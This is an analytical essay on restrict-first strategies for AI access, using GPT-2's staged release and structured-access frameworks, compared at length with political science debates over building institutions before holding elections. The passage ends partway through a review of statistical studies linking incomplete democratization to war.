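# Should access to powerful AI be restricted first and broadened later?

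## The proposal and the four premises it rests on

A restrict-first strategy initially gives a small group access to a powerful AI system, with the stated aim of widening access later. Developers and governments use it when they think the system could do serious damage if misused and that extra time would help defenders or lawmakers prepare. However, whoever holds the system in the meantime may never share it. OpenAI ran the best-known early trial of this strategy in 2019 with its language model GPT-2.

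### The staged release of GPT-2

GPT-2 can write whole paragraphs by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages, and the full version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications*, published on 14 February 2019, listed the misuses that worried the lab: misleading news stories, online impersonation, abusive or fake posts produced in bulk, and spam. Because of these concerns, OpenAI withheld the full model, its training data and its training code, and released only the smallest version.

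At that point OpenAI had no schedule for releasing the rest. It called the decision an experiment and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. It adopted the term staged release only in May. The term means releasing a model in steps, to more people or in stronger versions, with a check between steps. MIT Technology Review described this as a revision of OpenAI's stance, which seems right because the plan for lifting the restriction came three months after the restriction itself. The public versions grew from 124 million parameters in February to 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Selected partners studied the larger versions in the meantime.

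The pauses in GPT-2's nine-month release produced a fair amount of knowledge but not much protection. In August OpenAI reported a Cornell study in which 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles, though a person had chosen which samples the readers saw. OpenAI also estimated that a useful detector of machine-written text would have to be right at least 99.9% of the time, while existing methods reached the low to mid-90s. In November it reported credibility scores of 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. The small gap between the last two made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of anyone misusing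 it. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which the lab considered too low to rely on alone.

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues published a 1.5-billion-parameter copy before OpenAI released the original. Two master's students with no language modelling experience had built it using about $50,000 of computing.

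Critics had objected from the start. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, criticized OpenAI's comparison with responsible disclosure, the computer-security practice of keeping a flaw quiet until the manufacturer has fixed it. The EFF argued that no manufacturer can fix fake text, so no particular period of secrecy would lower the risk, and that OpenAI had given no date for ending it. It also doubted that a single lab could judge the effects of its own work. Zhang (2019), in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, argued that restricting access makes sense for destructive technologies, such as uranium, but not for deceptive ones. Deceptive technologies lose most of their force once the public knows about them, as happened with Photoshop, and Zhang thought secrecy would hinder that awareness. Zhang would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed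 to a date. A reply, The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, questioned the common assumption that access to AI is good in itself.

Clark (2024), who helped write the announcement, looked back on the affair in *Import AI 375*. He found that every misuse on the list had happened, but mostly with far better systems, much later, and with less effect than he had expected. He suspected that holding GPT-2 back had led to more copies than open publication would have, because other researchers wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. He also estimated that training such a model cost a few hundred dollars in 2024, down from perhaps $100,000.

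### From internal use to open weights

A developer has more choices than to publish or to withhold. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged the options on a scale from fully closed to fully open. These are the main stops along it:

| Form of access | What outsiders receive | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Nothing, and sometimes not even word that the system exists | There is nothing to withdraw |
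| Hosted access | A web page or chat window; the model stays on the developer's servers | Yes |
| API access | A connection through which other programs can query the model and sometimes adjust it | Yes |
| Open weights | The trained parameters, which anyone can download, run and alter | No |
| Fully open release | The parameters plus the training data, code and documentation | No |

Solaiman also lists staged release as a separate level, but it is easier to think of it as a move along the scale over time. OpenAI moved the full version of GPT-2 most of the way from closed to open in nine months.

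At almost any level of access, the developer can admit only people it has approved. This works tolerably well on a hosted system, because the developer can close an account, but it is weak protection for a model that people can download. Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers in 2023, and a week later they were on a public file-sharing site, as Seger, Ovadya and colleagues recount in *Democratising AI* (2023). Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but they leaked after 12 days.

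A single scale also leaves out much of what an access decision involves. *Position Paper* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) divides the decision into three parts: which group gets access, which component of the model it can access, and what it may do with that component. For example, a developer might let outside auditors inspect the weights while giving the public a chat window.

Structured access means letting people use a model through a service the developer controls, without giving them the model itself. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) starts from the fact that a model is both a file and a tool. Anyone who has the file also has the tool, but a developer can let people use the tool while keeping the file. The developer then needs two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the system and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from removing those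 limits or building a copy without them.

Publishing only part of the file is no substitute for restricting access. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its output was often offensive. Users couldn't generate text with the release alone, but they could find replacement code online and use the whole chatbot.

A developer who starts with hosted access can publish the weights later, but cannot undo publication. This is probably the best general argument for restricting access first, since it has some force even for someone quite unsure how dangerous a model is.

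### What "broadening" can mean

A promise of wider access can refer to four different changes, and a developer may deliver one while refusing the others.

Developers can broaden access by letting more people use a system, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. Tech Policy Press noted that anyone willing to pay could use GPT-3, but only Microsoft received the model itself, under an exclusive deal. According to *Beyond Release* (2025), access depends on resources (the means to run a system), usability (an interface people can handle) and utility (some use for what the system does), as well as permission.

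Existing users may find fewer capabilities blocked. For example, a public model might refuse to search software for security flaws, but a later version might do it on request. Many developers would rather use trusted access, which gives vetted users capabilities the public cannot have.

Outsiders may come to possess a model's weights. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argues that this matters because people with full access to a model, such as the staff of the company that hosts it, have enormous advantages over people who get only a "safe" interface. But Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* that an openly licensed system can still be unusable for anyone who lacks the data, computing power and expertise to run it.

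People may also gain a say in decisions about the system. Seger and colleagues separate four things that companies call democratising AI: spreading its use, its development, its profits and its governance. Governance differs from the other three because a public with real influence might choose to restrict access. Their example is an AI tool for drug discovery. Few people besides pharmaceutical researchers would gain much from using it, and others could use it to design poisons, so the public might sensibly prefer to leave the tool with the researchers and share the medicines. Siddarth, in *Four Approaches to Democratizing AI*, argues that spreading use and development will achieve very little without matching work on benefits and governance.

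OpenAI eventually let more people use GPT-2, made more of its capabilities available and released its weights. It consulted outsiders but made every decision itself. A developer's promise to "widen access" can't be checked until the developer says whether it means more users, more capabilities, released weights or a share in the decisions.

### The argument

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, gives the usual story as it stood in 2026. A new model looks useful for cyberattacks, say, and the developer gives it first to defenders, who repair their weak points, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos that year. Customers whom the developer has reason to trust come next. The story rests on an argument with four premises:

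1. Early wide access does serious harm.
2. People use the waiting time to prepare.
3. The restriction holds long enough for them to finish.
4. Those in control then widen access.

If all four premises are true, restricting access first and broadening it later can be better than opening it at once. This conclusion depends on every one of them.

Suppose early access would do no serious harm. The restriction then has costs and no benefit, since users go without a useful tool and outside researchers cannot study it. On Clark's account GPT-2 looks rather like this in hindsight. (The premise is really about risk, so a harmless outcome does not prove that the caution was wrong in February 2019.)

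If the danger is real but nobody uses the delay to prepare, the same harm happens later. Delay may still be worth something, but far less than its defenders expect. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), OpenAI wanted time to test GPT-2 for bias, to prepare for misuse and to let society adapt. A delay allows time for that work but doesn't ensure that anyone does it.

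The restriction may also end before defenders are ready. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) defines D as the time when the chosen defenders have their protection running, A as the time when capable attackers get an adequate substitute from somewhere else, and R as the date of public release. The defenders have a real head start only if D < min(A, R), meaning that their protection is running before either of the other events. Theft, copying and rival models all bring A forward. If well-funded attackers can find a substitute faster than ordinary defenders can, restriction delays the defenders more than the attackers. Even then, Commey does not conclude that release is better, because release would also equip casual attackers who have no other source.

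In the remaining case, everything goes to plan but those in control still keep the system to themselves. The restriction is then permanent, which can be right. Seger and colleagues mention treaties on nuclear weapons and legal limits on certain medicines. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would sort AI systems by capability and offer the most capable only through hosted services or access agreements, with identity checks, logging and the power to revoke access. But anyone arguing for permanent restriction has to count the concentration of power as a lasting drawback. The promise of later opening makes that drawback look temporary, so anyone who expects the holder to break the promise should judge the proposal as one for permanent restriction.

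The proposal needs all four premises to be true. Someone who gave each an 80% chance and treated them as independent should give all four together about 41%. The real figure is probably lower, because the premises conflict. A restriction holds best when the holder has no serious rival and nothing leaks, and in those conditions nobody outside can force the holder to open up. OpenAI gave up very little when it finished releasing GPT-2, because others had already published larger models, so that release is weak evidence about what a developer would do with a system nobody else can match. Companies can earn more by admitting more paying users, but that gives them no reason to hand over the weights or a share in the decisions. Clark has the same worry about governments. He calls policy a ratchet and expects states to keep whatever power over AI they receive.

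### Why the history of democratization bears on this

Political history offers a longer record than AI releases, most of which involved systems that turned out to be cheap to copy. Rulers have often told their subjects that the country is not ready for elections but will hold them once its institutions are strong enough. Political scientists call the view that supports this argument sequencing. It holds that a working state and the rule of law should be in place before competitive mass elections. The opposing view, gradualism, holds that political competition should start early and grow in steps. Staged release has something of both, since OpenAI released a small version of GPT-2 immediately and withheld the large one until later.

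In the comparison, the ruler stands for whoever controls access to the AI system, whether a company, a government or both. The institutions stand for what has to work before wide access is safe: repaired software, reliable tests, and laws with officials able to enforce them. The excluded public stands for everyone still waiting for access, including defenders the developer left off the list. The opening stands for the widening of access, in whichever sense the company or government promised it.

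The four premises carry over fairly easily to the argument for delaying elections, which assumes that early elections do serious harm, that the ruler uses the delay to build institutions, that the regime lasts long enough to finish them, and that the ruler then gives up power. History offers a good deal of evidence about whether people who hold power for a time use that time to prepare, and whether they give the power up, but none about how dangerous a given model is or how fast a rival can copy it.

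The comparison with voting is limited because a vote is a claim to share in rule, while a model is a tool. Citizens without a vote live under laws that other people make for them, and on most democratic theories this wrongs them even when the laws are good. Lacking access to a model may be a serious loss, but societies withhold many tools, such as explosives, without denying anyone's standing as a citizen. Delaying access is therefore easier to justify than delaying elections. The historical record is a better guide to how the holders of AI systems will behave than to what they owe the people waiting for access.

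The difference is smaller in some cases. A say in decisions about AI is a share in rule in the ordinary sense, so the comparison is nearly exact for people waiting for that. A tool can also become strong enough to give its owners power over everyone else, and Solaiman treats the concentration of power in a few rich companies as one of the main arguments for providing access at all. A system that can find weaknesses in other people's computers is much closer to that point than a program that helps with essays, which is nowhere near it.

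## The dispute over whether institutions must come before elections

The modern case for building institutions before holding elections began as an attack on an optimistic theory. In the 1950s and early 1960s, many American social scientists thought economic growth would pay for schools, schooling would change people's values, and the new values would lead to democratic politics. Huntington (1968), in *Political Order in Changing Societies*, replied that these changes often work against one another, and that newly independent countries were mostly becoming more disorderly. The dispute peaked in 2007, when the *Journal of Democracy* published a direct attack on putting institutions first, known as sequencing, and then a round of replies. By then the dispute mattered a good deal for policy, because the United States was struggling to build a democracy in Iraq, and elections in Lebanon and the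 Palestinian territories had strengthened Hezbollah and Hamas.

### Participation without institutions

Huntington's *Political Development and Political Decay* (1965) starts from Tocqueville's idea that people's skill at organizing themselves has to grow as fast as their equality. In much of the world, Huntington thought, political participation was growing much faster than that skill. His 1968 book turns the thought into three ratios:

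- social frustration = social mobilization ÷ economic development
- political participation = social frustration ÷ opportunities to move up in life
- political instability = political participation ÷ political institutionalization

Social mobilization happens when people leave their villages, learn to read and start to want more. If the economy grows too slowly to satisfy them, they become frustrated, and if they can't improve their lives by changing jobs or towns, they turn to politics. Strong parties, legislatures and courts can absorb their demands. Where these are weak, each group uses whatever means it has, so students riot, workers strike and soldiers stage coups. Huntington called this condition praetorianism. Most of these quantities have no units, but the last ratio, of political participation to institutional strength, implies that a government can reduce instability by strengthening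 institutions or slowing participation.

Writers later called the plan that follows from this "authoritarian transition". According to *Political order in Egypt*, published by the Stanford research centre CDDRL, Huntington thought authoritarian governments might keep order and promote growth while parties, unions and professional associations developed. The governments would move to democracy once their countries could accommodate broad participation peacefully.

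Huntington's book gives a good reason to doubt that last step. He describes a "king's dilemma", in which a modernizing monarch has to concentrate power to push reforms through, and then finds it hard to share that power with the new groups the reforms have created. Preparing a country for wider participation can therefore leave its ruler less able to allow it. Huntington also considered the Soviet Union as politically developed as the United States and Britain. In a 2006 foreword to the book, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama compares the Soviet system to a Potemkin village, which looked powerful almost until the end but collapsed because the people living under it didn't believe in it. If Huntington could misjudge the strength of Soviet institutions, a ruler with an interest in the answer is unlikely to judge reliably when a country is ready.

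Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* (1971) describes a form of sequencing that doesn't require a dictator. Dahl measured political systems by how freely opponents can organize and compete against the government, and by what share of the people may take part. A country can let a small elite compete and then widen the franchise, roughly as England and Sweden did. It can give almost everyone the vote before there is meaningful competition, as Germany did between the Empire and the Weimar Republic. Or it can attempt both at once, as France did after 1789.

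Dahl thought the first of these routes the safest, because competition depends on trust. A government will let its opponents win only if it expects them to leave it alone afterwards. A few people with similar backgrounds and interests can build this trust more easily than a whole population can, and newcomers who join in stages learn the rules from those already taking part. But Dahl thought most countries could no longer take this route, since few people now accept a system that gives the vote only to the rich.

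Brett's *Problematizing the Democratic Imperative* defends a similar sequence for weak African states, using the work of Douglass North, John Wallis and Barry Weingast. In their account, elites first turn their personal privileges into rights that hold among themselves, and only later extend these rights to everyone else. Brett still thinks most autocrats in Africa damaged the states they ran.

In both accounts, the small group is made up of rivals who can check one another. A restrict-first strategy for AI shares this feature only if several independent parties hold the system or have a say over it. If one company controls access and chooses the other members of the group, that company resembles Huntington's modernizing ruler much more than Dahl's competing elite.

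### Liberty before voting

Fareed Zakaria, a student of Huntington's, updated the argument for the 1990s. Carothers (2007) recounts in *How Democracies Emerge* that Zakaria was alarmed by newly elected leaders, in countries from Peru to Kazakhstan, who restricted rights and abused their power. Zakaria called such systems illiberal democracies. In *The Future of Freedom* (2003), he separated two ideas that Westerners tend to conflate: democracy, which concerns how a country picks its government, and constitutional liberalism, which concerns what any government, elected or not, may do to people. Either can exist without the other. Under British rule, for example, Hong Kong had courts that protected property and speech but did not have elections.

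This distinction alone doesn't show that liberty should come first, so Zakaria adds a claim about how rulers behave. Berman (2007), in *How Democracy Was Born*, notes that Zakaria openly supports authoritarian regimes in many situations because he expects them to create the conditions for democracy more often than weak democracies do. This is premise 2, that people use the waiting time to prepare, and his critics have focused on it.

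### Why elections can lead to war

Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder come to sequencing from the study of war. Many scholars treat it as close to a law that democracies do not fight each other, and Mansfield and Snyder, in *Turbulent Transitions*, point out that President Clinton used this law to explain why America promoted democracy abroad. They have no quarrel with established democracies. Their concern is with countries on the way there, which they think are especially likely to fight both civil and foreign wars if their institutions are weak. Their book *Electing to Fight* (2005) explains why, roughly as follows:

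1. An authoritarian regime weakens, and large numbers of people enter politics for the first time.
2. Officers, officials and other groups that did well under the old regime could lose their position, and now need popular support to keep it.
3. They turn to nationalism, which lets them claim to act for the people without answering to them, and lets them treat opponents as traitors.
4. Rival politicians try to outdo them. Weak courts and parties cannot restrain the contest, and journalists without independence or training repeat false claims about foreign or ethnic enemies.
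5. Leaders who have promised to be tough cannot easily back down, and some of their quarrels become wars.

Good institutions would interrupt this process at several points. If courts protect people who lose office, old elites have less to fear from an election. Organized parties give politicians other ways to win votes, and a professional press can expose an invented threat. Without these institutions, an election rewards politicians who invent threats.

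Mansfield and Snyder (2007) add in *Exchange* that democratizing in the wrong order can mobilize illiberal forces strong enough to block democracy long afterwards. The case for waiting depends heavily on this claim, because if a failed attempt did no lasting harm, a country could try again.

Mansfield and Snyder are less helpful on how a country becomes ready for elections. Their paper *Prone to Violence* found that every Arab state had at least one risk factor for violent democratization. Several had average incomes below $2,000 a year, and several had adult illiteracy above 20%. Lebanon had the best figures, but it was divided among armed ethnic groups that distrusted one another. The paper's advice was to "be patient and get the sequence right". But when every state in a region has a risk factor, this advice gives rulers a reason to delay elections and no reason to reduce the risks.

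### Carothers's reply

Thomas Carothers studies democracy promotion at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington. In a January 2007 article, he accepts that new democracies often go wrong but objects to the proposed remedy. He thinks it overestimates how willing and able autocrats are to prepare their countries for democracy, and how much outsiders can influence the order of events.

Carothers argues that autocrats have little reason to build the rule of law, because it would limit their own power. An independent judge can rule against the president, equality before the law exposes the president's friends to prosecution, and respect for political rights protects the opposition. The wish for economic growth doesn't provide much of a motive either, because countries can grow without making much progress on the rule of law. But autocrats do like the theory that institutions must come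 before elections. Carothers (2009), in *Rule of Law Temptations*, observes that Chinese officials and Egypt's president Hosni Mubarak both used it, since it let them present holding on to power as the correct path to eventual democracy.

This part of the argument depends somewhat on how one defines the rule of law. Carothers includes political and civil rights, so by his definition an autocrat could hardly establish it and remain an autocrat. Some of Carothers's opponents have in mind something narrower, such as enforcing contracts fairly and punishing thieves, which an autocrat might do. Carothers would answer that this is only rule *by* law, which a ruler can use to control people and withdraw when it becomes inconvenient. I think he is right that it is a poor foundation for elections, because the courts that matter most in an election are those that can overrule the government.

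Autocrats may also be unable to build an effective state, because it needs officials with some independence and authority, and such officials threaten a ruler who depends on personal loyalty. Carothers blames generations of authoritarian rule for the weak states of Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa, where rulers often claimed to be strengthening the state and its laws. He acknowledges only a few exceptions, mostly in Asia. Weak states could be partly a cause of authoritarian rule, since they are easier for a strongman to seize. Still, if authoritarian rule reliably built strong states, these regions should have many more of them.

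Carothers argues that elected leaders face no built-in conflict between the rule of law and their hold on power. A change of government breaks up corrupt networks inside the state, and free newspapers can report abuses that a dictator would hide. He doesn't claim that elected governments do well. New ones often become corrupt, think only about surviving the next few years, or violate rights to satisfy voters who are afraid of crime. Italy has been a democracy for generations and still has chronic problems with the rule of law.

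He also doubts that rulers can make people wait. When an authoritarian government collapses, as Indonesia's did in the late 1990s, citizens usually demand elections even if the country is badly prepared for them. Most governments that manage to postpone elections have oil money or very fast growth, like that of China and Vietnam. This is an objection to premise 3, that the restriction holds long enough. It also raises a problem for sequencing, because institutions take decades to build and a ruler secure enough to last that long is under little pressure to leave.

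Mansfield and Snyder address much of their advice to Western governments, but Carothers thinks outsiders can't do much to help. In his view, countries usually democratize because their own citizens want political power, and foreign officials don't choose when that happens. His objection is weaker for AI, because a developer decides the order of its own releases, at least until a rival catches up.

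Carothers also rejects the claim, common among advocates of sequencing, that Europe and North America built the rule of law first and added democracy later. He argues that in the United States the two developed together, in fits and starts. In the nineteenth century the country had elections alongside slavery and frontier justice, and neither its democracy nor its rule of law functioned well until the twentieth century.

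### How gradualism differs from waiting and rushing

Carothers's alternative is gradualism, which can sound like sequencing at a slower speed. The two differ mainly in what happens during the wait.

| | Sequencing | Gradualism | Immediate elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has to exist first | A well-functioning state and the rule of law | A minimal state that controls the use of force | Little beyond the removal of the old regime |
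| What happens next | The ruler builds institutions without serious competition | Competition starts small and grows while institutions develop | National elections, with institutions to follow |
| The main danger | The ruler never opens the system | The ruler stops partway | Violence, or an elected strongman |

Carothers agrees that a country needs a government with basic functions and a monopoly of force before it can democratize, but he doesn't think it should wait for capable, efficient and impartial institutions. Poverty, ethnic division, wealth concentrated in a few sources and undemocratic neighbours all make success less likely to varying degrees, but in his view none of them automatically rules a country out.

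In a fully authoritarian country, the early steps might be to tolerate independent associations and newspapers and to hold local elections. Where a regime already allows some competition, the task is to make that competition more meaningful. Carothers doesn't recommend this approach everywhere. He thinks some countries are ready to hold free national elections soon, and he sees no sign of movement toward democracy in others.

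In my view, the best argument for starting early is one Brett makes while defending preconditions. What Brett calls the start-up problem is that democratic institutions work only where people have the necessary skills, which they can acquire only where such institutions exist. A long wait does not solve this problem, but electing a town council might, and the damage is limited if the town is run badly.

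Gradualism has a weakness too, which Carothers himself had described four years earlier in *Is Gradualism Possible?* (2003). He found that only a handful of countries, including Chile, Mexico, Taiwan and South Korea, had reached democracy through a controlled opening from the top. In dozens of others, the old regime had collapsed. Many Arab governments had learned to loosen control a little when pressure built up, then stop, which let them look like reformers without risking their positions. In the successful cases, opposition parties could eventually compete for the most powerful offices, and the rulers accepted defeat.

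This suggests that one can tell a real gradual opening from a fake one by asking whether any planned step could cause the ruler to lose power. The same question is worth asking about an AI developer that widens access only by adding customers.

### The exchange of July 2007

Snyder and Fukuyama had already debated Carothers in person that January. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2007), which hosted the event, Snyder stressed the great harm done by failed democratization and wanted the United States to give elections less priority. Fukuyama stressed that consolidating a state is slow and difficult. The *Journal of Democracy* then published written replies from both sides in its July issue.

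Mansfield and Snyder repeated that states with coherent institutions have often democratized peacefully and that others risk bloodshed. But they qualified their rule, saying that democracy promoters should "try to" build institutions before encouraging mass competitive elections, and only "whenever possible". These institutions were also fairly modest: a functioning bureaucracy and "the elements needed to construct a sound legal system". That is fairly close to the minimal state Carothers himself requires. The two sides still disagreed about whether competition should begin while those elements were improving, and about who could be trusted to develop them.

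According to Carnegie's summary of Carothers (2007), *The Debate on “Sequencing”*, Carothers complains that Mansfield and Snyder misdescribe his position and never answer his central claims, that authoritarian rule is inherently at odds with building a democratic state and that gradual reform is more promising than indefinite delay. The complaint seems fair about autocrats' motives. Mansfield and Snyder explain in detail what goes wrong when elections come early, but say much less about why a ruler would use extra time well. Showing that early elections are dangerous supports premise 1, that early wide access does serious harm, but can't establish the other three premises.

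Fukuyama (2007), in *Exchange*, largely sided with Carothers against delaying democracy until a country has achieved a liberal rule of law and economic growth. But he thought Carothers had neglected an earlier stage, the creation of a coherent nation, which has to come before a state. People have usually created nations by moving borders or populations, seldom without violence. African governments kept their colonial borders after independence, and Fukuyama thinks the international norm against changing them has contributed to the weakness of African states.

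His reply usefully separates two kinds of institution. Rulers have strong reasons to build armies and tax offices, and often have, but they have few reasons to build courts that can overrule them. An autocrat might therefore build the first kind and never start on the second. AI developers may have similarly mixed motives, since better security protects their property while outside oversight limits what they can do with it.

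Fukuyama (2015) still worried about weak states, and argued in *Why Is Democracy Performing So Poorly?* that many new democracies had disappointed their citizens because state capacity had not kept pace with demands for accountability. This is close to Huntington's diagnosis, but someone can accept it and still agree with Carothers that dictators are the wrong people to build that capacity.

### Berman and the failed first attempts

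Sheri Berman disagrees with Mansfield and Snyder about whether democratic failures last. In *Exchange* (2007), she describes West European political development as a series of false starts and temporary reversals, and argues that these failures helped to discredit the old order and prepare for the one that replaced it.

Berman's main example is France. In 1791 it became a constitutional monarchy with limited suffrage, the kind of moderate reform that scholars tend to favor, but this satisfied almost nobody. The republic that replaced it promised universal suffrage and civil rights, then executed between 20,000 and 40,000 people during the Terror, and ended in Napoleon's coup of 1799. A second republic followed in 1848. Voters elected Napoleon's nephew as president, and three years later he overthrew it. By Berman's count, France took more than 150 years to reach stable democracy.

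Countries known for gradual progress also had violent histories. England's parliamentary politics became calm only after a civil war and Oliver Cromwell's dictatorship. Berman cites the historian Simon Schama's estimate that the fighting, and the hunger and disease it caused, had killed at least a quarter of a million people in England, Scotland and Wales by 1660. The United States needed a civil war and then another century before the national government secured democratic rights for the whole population.

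Berman thinks each failure left something behind. When the French monarchy returned in 1814, the king could not restore absolute rule and had to accept a constitution, a parliament and equality before the law. After 1945 Italians and Germans could revive parties, local governments and newspapers from earlier liberal periods.

This is good evidence that democracy can succeed after an early failure, but much weaker evidence that the failure helps. Berman studies countries that eventually succeeded, so her sample leaves out places where a failed attempt led only to further failures. Her account of 1945 also gives much of the credit to military defeat, foreign occupation and American money. Even if the failures did help a country recover a century later, the people who died in the Terror did not benefit, and a policymaker can reasonably want to avoid such an episode.

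Imperial Germany is the most interesting case in her article because it is difficult for both sides of the dispute. The state that Bismarck founded in 1871 had a fairly efficient civil service working under the rule of law, which is close to what advocates of sequencing ask for. It also had an elected parliament, the Reichstag, which could block laws but could not dismiss the government. Decent institutions did not lead the regime to liberalize, even though by 1914 most voters backed parties that wanted it to. Nor did they keep the democracy that followed the First World War from collapsing into Nazism.

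Yet Germany also fits Mansfield and Snyder's theory. Berman reports that some German conservatives were willing to risk military adventures to distract the public and prevent democratization, although historians still dispute whether this drove policy in the summer of 1914. If it did, the danger came from an old elite trying to keep its position under growing popular pressure, and delaying democratization further might have given that elite more time to do damage.

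Berman later moved somewhat closer to the sequencers. In her longer history of European democracy, which Carothers (2019) reviews in *A Good Democracy Is Hard to Find*, she concludes that liberal democracy is most likely to succeed where there is national unity and a strong state. But she also found that some of Europe's most striking advances in building states and nations came only after people had overthrown a dictatorship. By then she largely agreed with the sequencers about the conditions democracy needs, but they still disagreed about whether dictators create those conditions.

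Berman's optimism about failure applies to AI only where people can recover from the harm. A society can learn from a flood of machine-written spam, but an attack that kills a great many people is much harder to treat as a useful false start. Her argument should therefore be fairly persuasive only to people who expect a given system's harms to be recoverable.

### What each side has to show

Historical examples alone will not settle the dispute, because each side can choose its comparison. Advocates of sequencing can compare a successful autocracy with a failed democracy, while critics can compare a typical autocracy with a democracy that succeeded after several attempts. Wilson (2012) adds that claims about the order of events are hard to test statistically and easier to examine through case studies. A fair test requires choosing countries in similar condition and following all of them,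 including those that never became democracies.

Advocates of sequencing therefore have to establish whether countries with weak institutions build capable states and independent courts more often if they postpone competitive elections than similar countries that don't. They also have to establish whether rulers in the countries that postpone elections then hold ones they can lose.

The question for gradualists is whether, among the same countries, those that introduce limited electoral competition early and widen it in steps reach stable democracy more often than those that wait, without suffering more war and repression.

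## What cross-country studies show about the order

Political scientists can't assign some countries to build institutions first and others to hold elections first, so they compare what countries have actually done. Their statistical studies of sequencing mostly look at one of three outcomes: whether a country goes to war, how fast its economy grows, or whether its democracy survives. The evidence that having certain institutions in place early helps is fairly good for democratic survival, shaky for avoiding war, and almost absent for growth.

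Two problems affect all of this work, and the first is selection. Denmark built a capable state, then democratized, then became rich. It differs in many ways besides this order from a poor country that held elections under a weak state, and any of those differences could explain why Denmark did better. Gjerløw, Knutsen and Wig (2022), in *Democracy Works, Even in Weak States*, complain that earlier researchers often relied on comparisons like this one.

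The other problem is reverse causation, where the supposed effect is partly the cause. Honest officials may help a democracy last, but a democracy that has lasted eighty years has also had that long to remove corrupt officials. A researcher who looks only at today's countries will find honest officials and old democracies together, whichever caused the other.

### War

The main statistical evidence that incomplete democratization is dangerous comes from Mansfield and Snyder's *Democratic Transitions, Institutional Strength, and War* (2002). They covered the states of the international system from 1816 to 1992, and their main test used 9,229 country-years (each is one country observed for one year). They classified regimes as autocratic, mixed or democratic on a scale from −10 to 10. A move from autocracy to a mixed regime within five years counted as an incomplete transition, and a move to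 full democracy counted as a complete one. They then checked whether each country entered a foreign war in the following year.

Mansfield and Snyder measured institutional strength with an index from 0 to 10, which averaged 5.6. The table shows the yearly chance of entering a war for a state that is neither a major power nor fighting a civil war. Mansfield and Snyder reported the figures for the two kinds of transition, and the figures for countries with no regime change are calculated from their coefficients.

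| Institutional index | Incomplete transition | Complete transition | No regime change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.3% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 7.1% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| 4 | 4.4% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| 5 | 2.7% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 1.8% | 2.4% |
| 7 | 1.0% | no wars observed | 2.4% |

When a country's institutions are very weak, an incomplete transition makes war almost five times as likely. Mansfield and Snyder also tried three narrower measures of regime change. Two gave about the same multiple, and the third, which covers how a country recruits its chief executive, gave a much larger one.

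The extra risk disappears at about the average level of the index. So even if these estimates are entirely correct, they give a country no reason to wait until its institutions are excellent.

Chile illustrates the proposed process. In 1874 it gave the vote to all men who owned property, while its central institutions were still weak (it scored 3 on the index). Five years later Bolivia raised taxes on Chilean nitrate companies in its territory. Opposition parties wanted an issue to use against President Pinto before the congressional elections, and mining interests planted pro-war stories in the press. Pinto had hoped to avoid war but declared it against Bolivia and its ally Peru.

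Mansfield and Snyder's result held when they compared each country only with itself, when they left out the years of the two world wars and the Korean War, and, with few exceptions, when they measured transitions over periods ranging from one to ten years. They later tested for reverse causation and found that wars did very little to bring about the transitions.

The index is a serious weakness. A country reasonably scores higher if it has settled rules for political competition and for choosing its leader, but it also scores higher if the chief executive faces few constraints and local governments have little independence. The index therefore measures concentrated power as well as orderly procedure, so an orderly dictatorship could score well. Mansfield and Snyder nevertheless conclude that outsiders should promote impartial courts, election commissions, professional journalists and competent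 bureaucrats before they press for fully competitive elections. This may be good advice, but the index doesn't directly measure any of these things, and a court that restrained the president could lower a country's score.

The results are also weaker for starting wars than for entering them. States that had begun to democratize started more wars, but this was statistically clear only when Mansfield and Snyder measured the transition over seven years or more. They found no sign that institutional strength changed this pattern. Countries were also more likely to start wars in the first year or two after becoming full democracies, as Turkey did when it invaded Cyprus in 1974.

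Narang and Nelson (2009) raised a more damaging objection in *Who Are These Belligerent Democratizers?* They reexamined the data and found very few cases in which a country with weak institutions went to war after an incomplete transition. The statistical relationship between incomplete democratization and war depended entirely on the break-up of the Ottoman Empire before the First World War.

This can happen because the statistical method fits a smooth curve through all the data. It produces an estimate for countries at index 2 even if hardly any of them fought a war, so a few unusual cases can change the curve's shape a lot. The Ottoman case is also hard to interpret. The empire restored its constitution in 1908, and within five years it had lost wars to Italy and to a league of Balkan states. Politics inside the new regime may have made these wars more likely. But the empire had been losing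 territory for decades, and its decline could explain both why reformers demanded a constitution and why its neighbours attacked.

In their reply, *Pathways to War in Democratic Transitions*, Mansfield and Snyder (2009) stand by their account of elites who turn to nationalism where institutions are weak. That account could well be true. The Chilean story is convincing by itself, and a mechanism can be real even when it operates too rarely to show up in statistics. But a handful of cases is too few to estimate how much more likely war becomes, so policymakers should not rely on the fivefold figure.

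Later research has added a measurement problem. *Democratization in Conflict Studies* compares seven measures of regime change and finds that they do not agree closely, even though the underlying measures of democracy do. Two scales that both classify Sweden as a democracy and North Korea as a non-democracy can still give different years for when Turkey crossed the threshold between the two, and studies of transitions depend on those borderline years.

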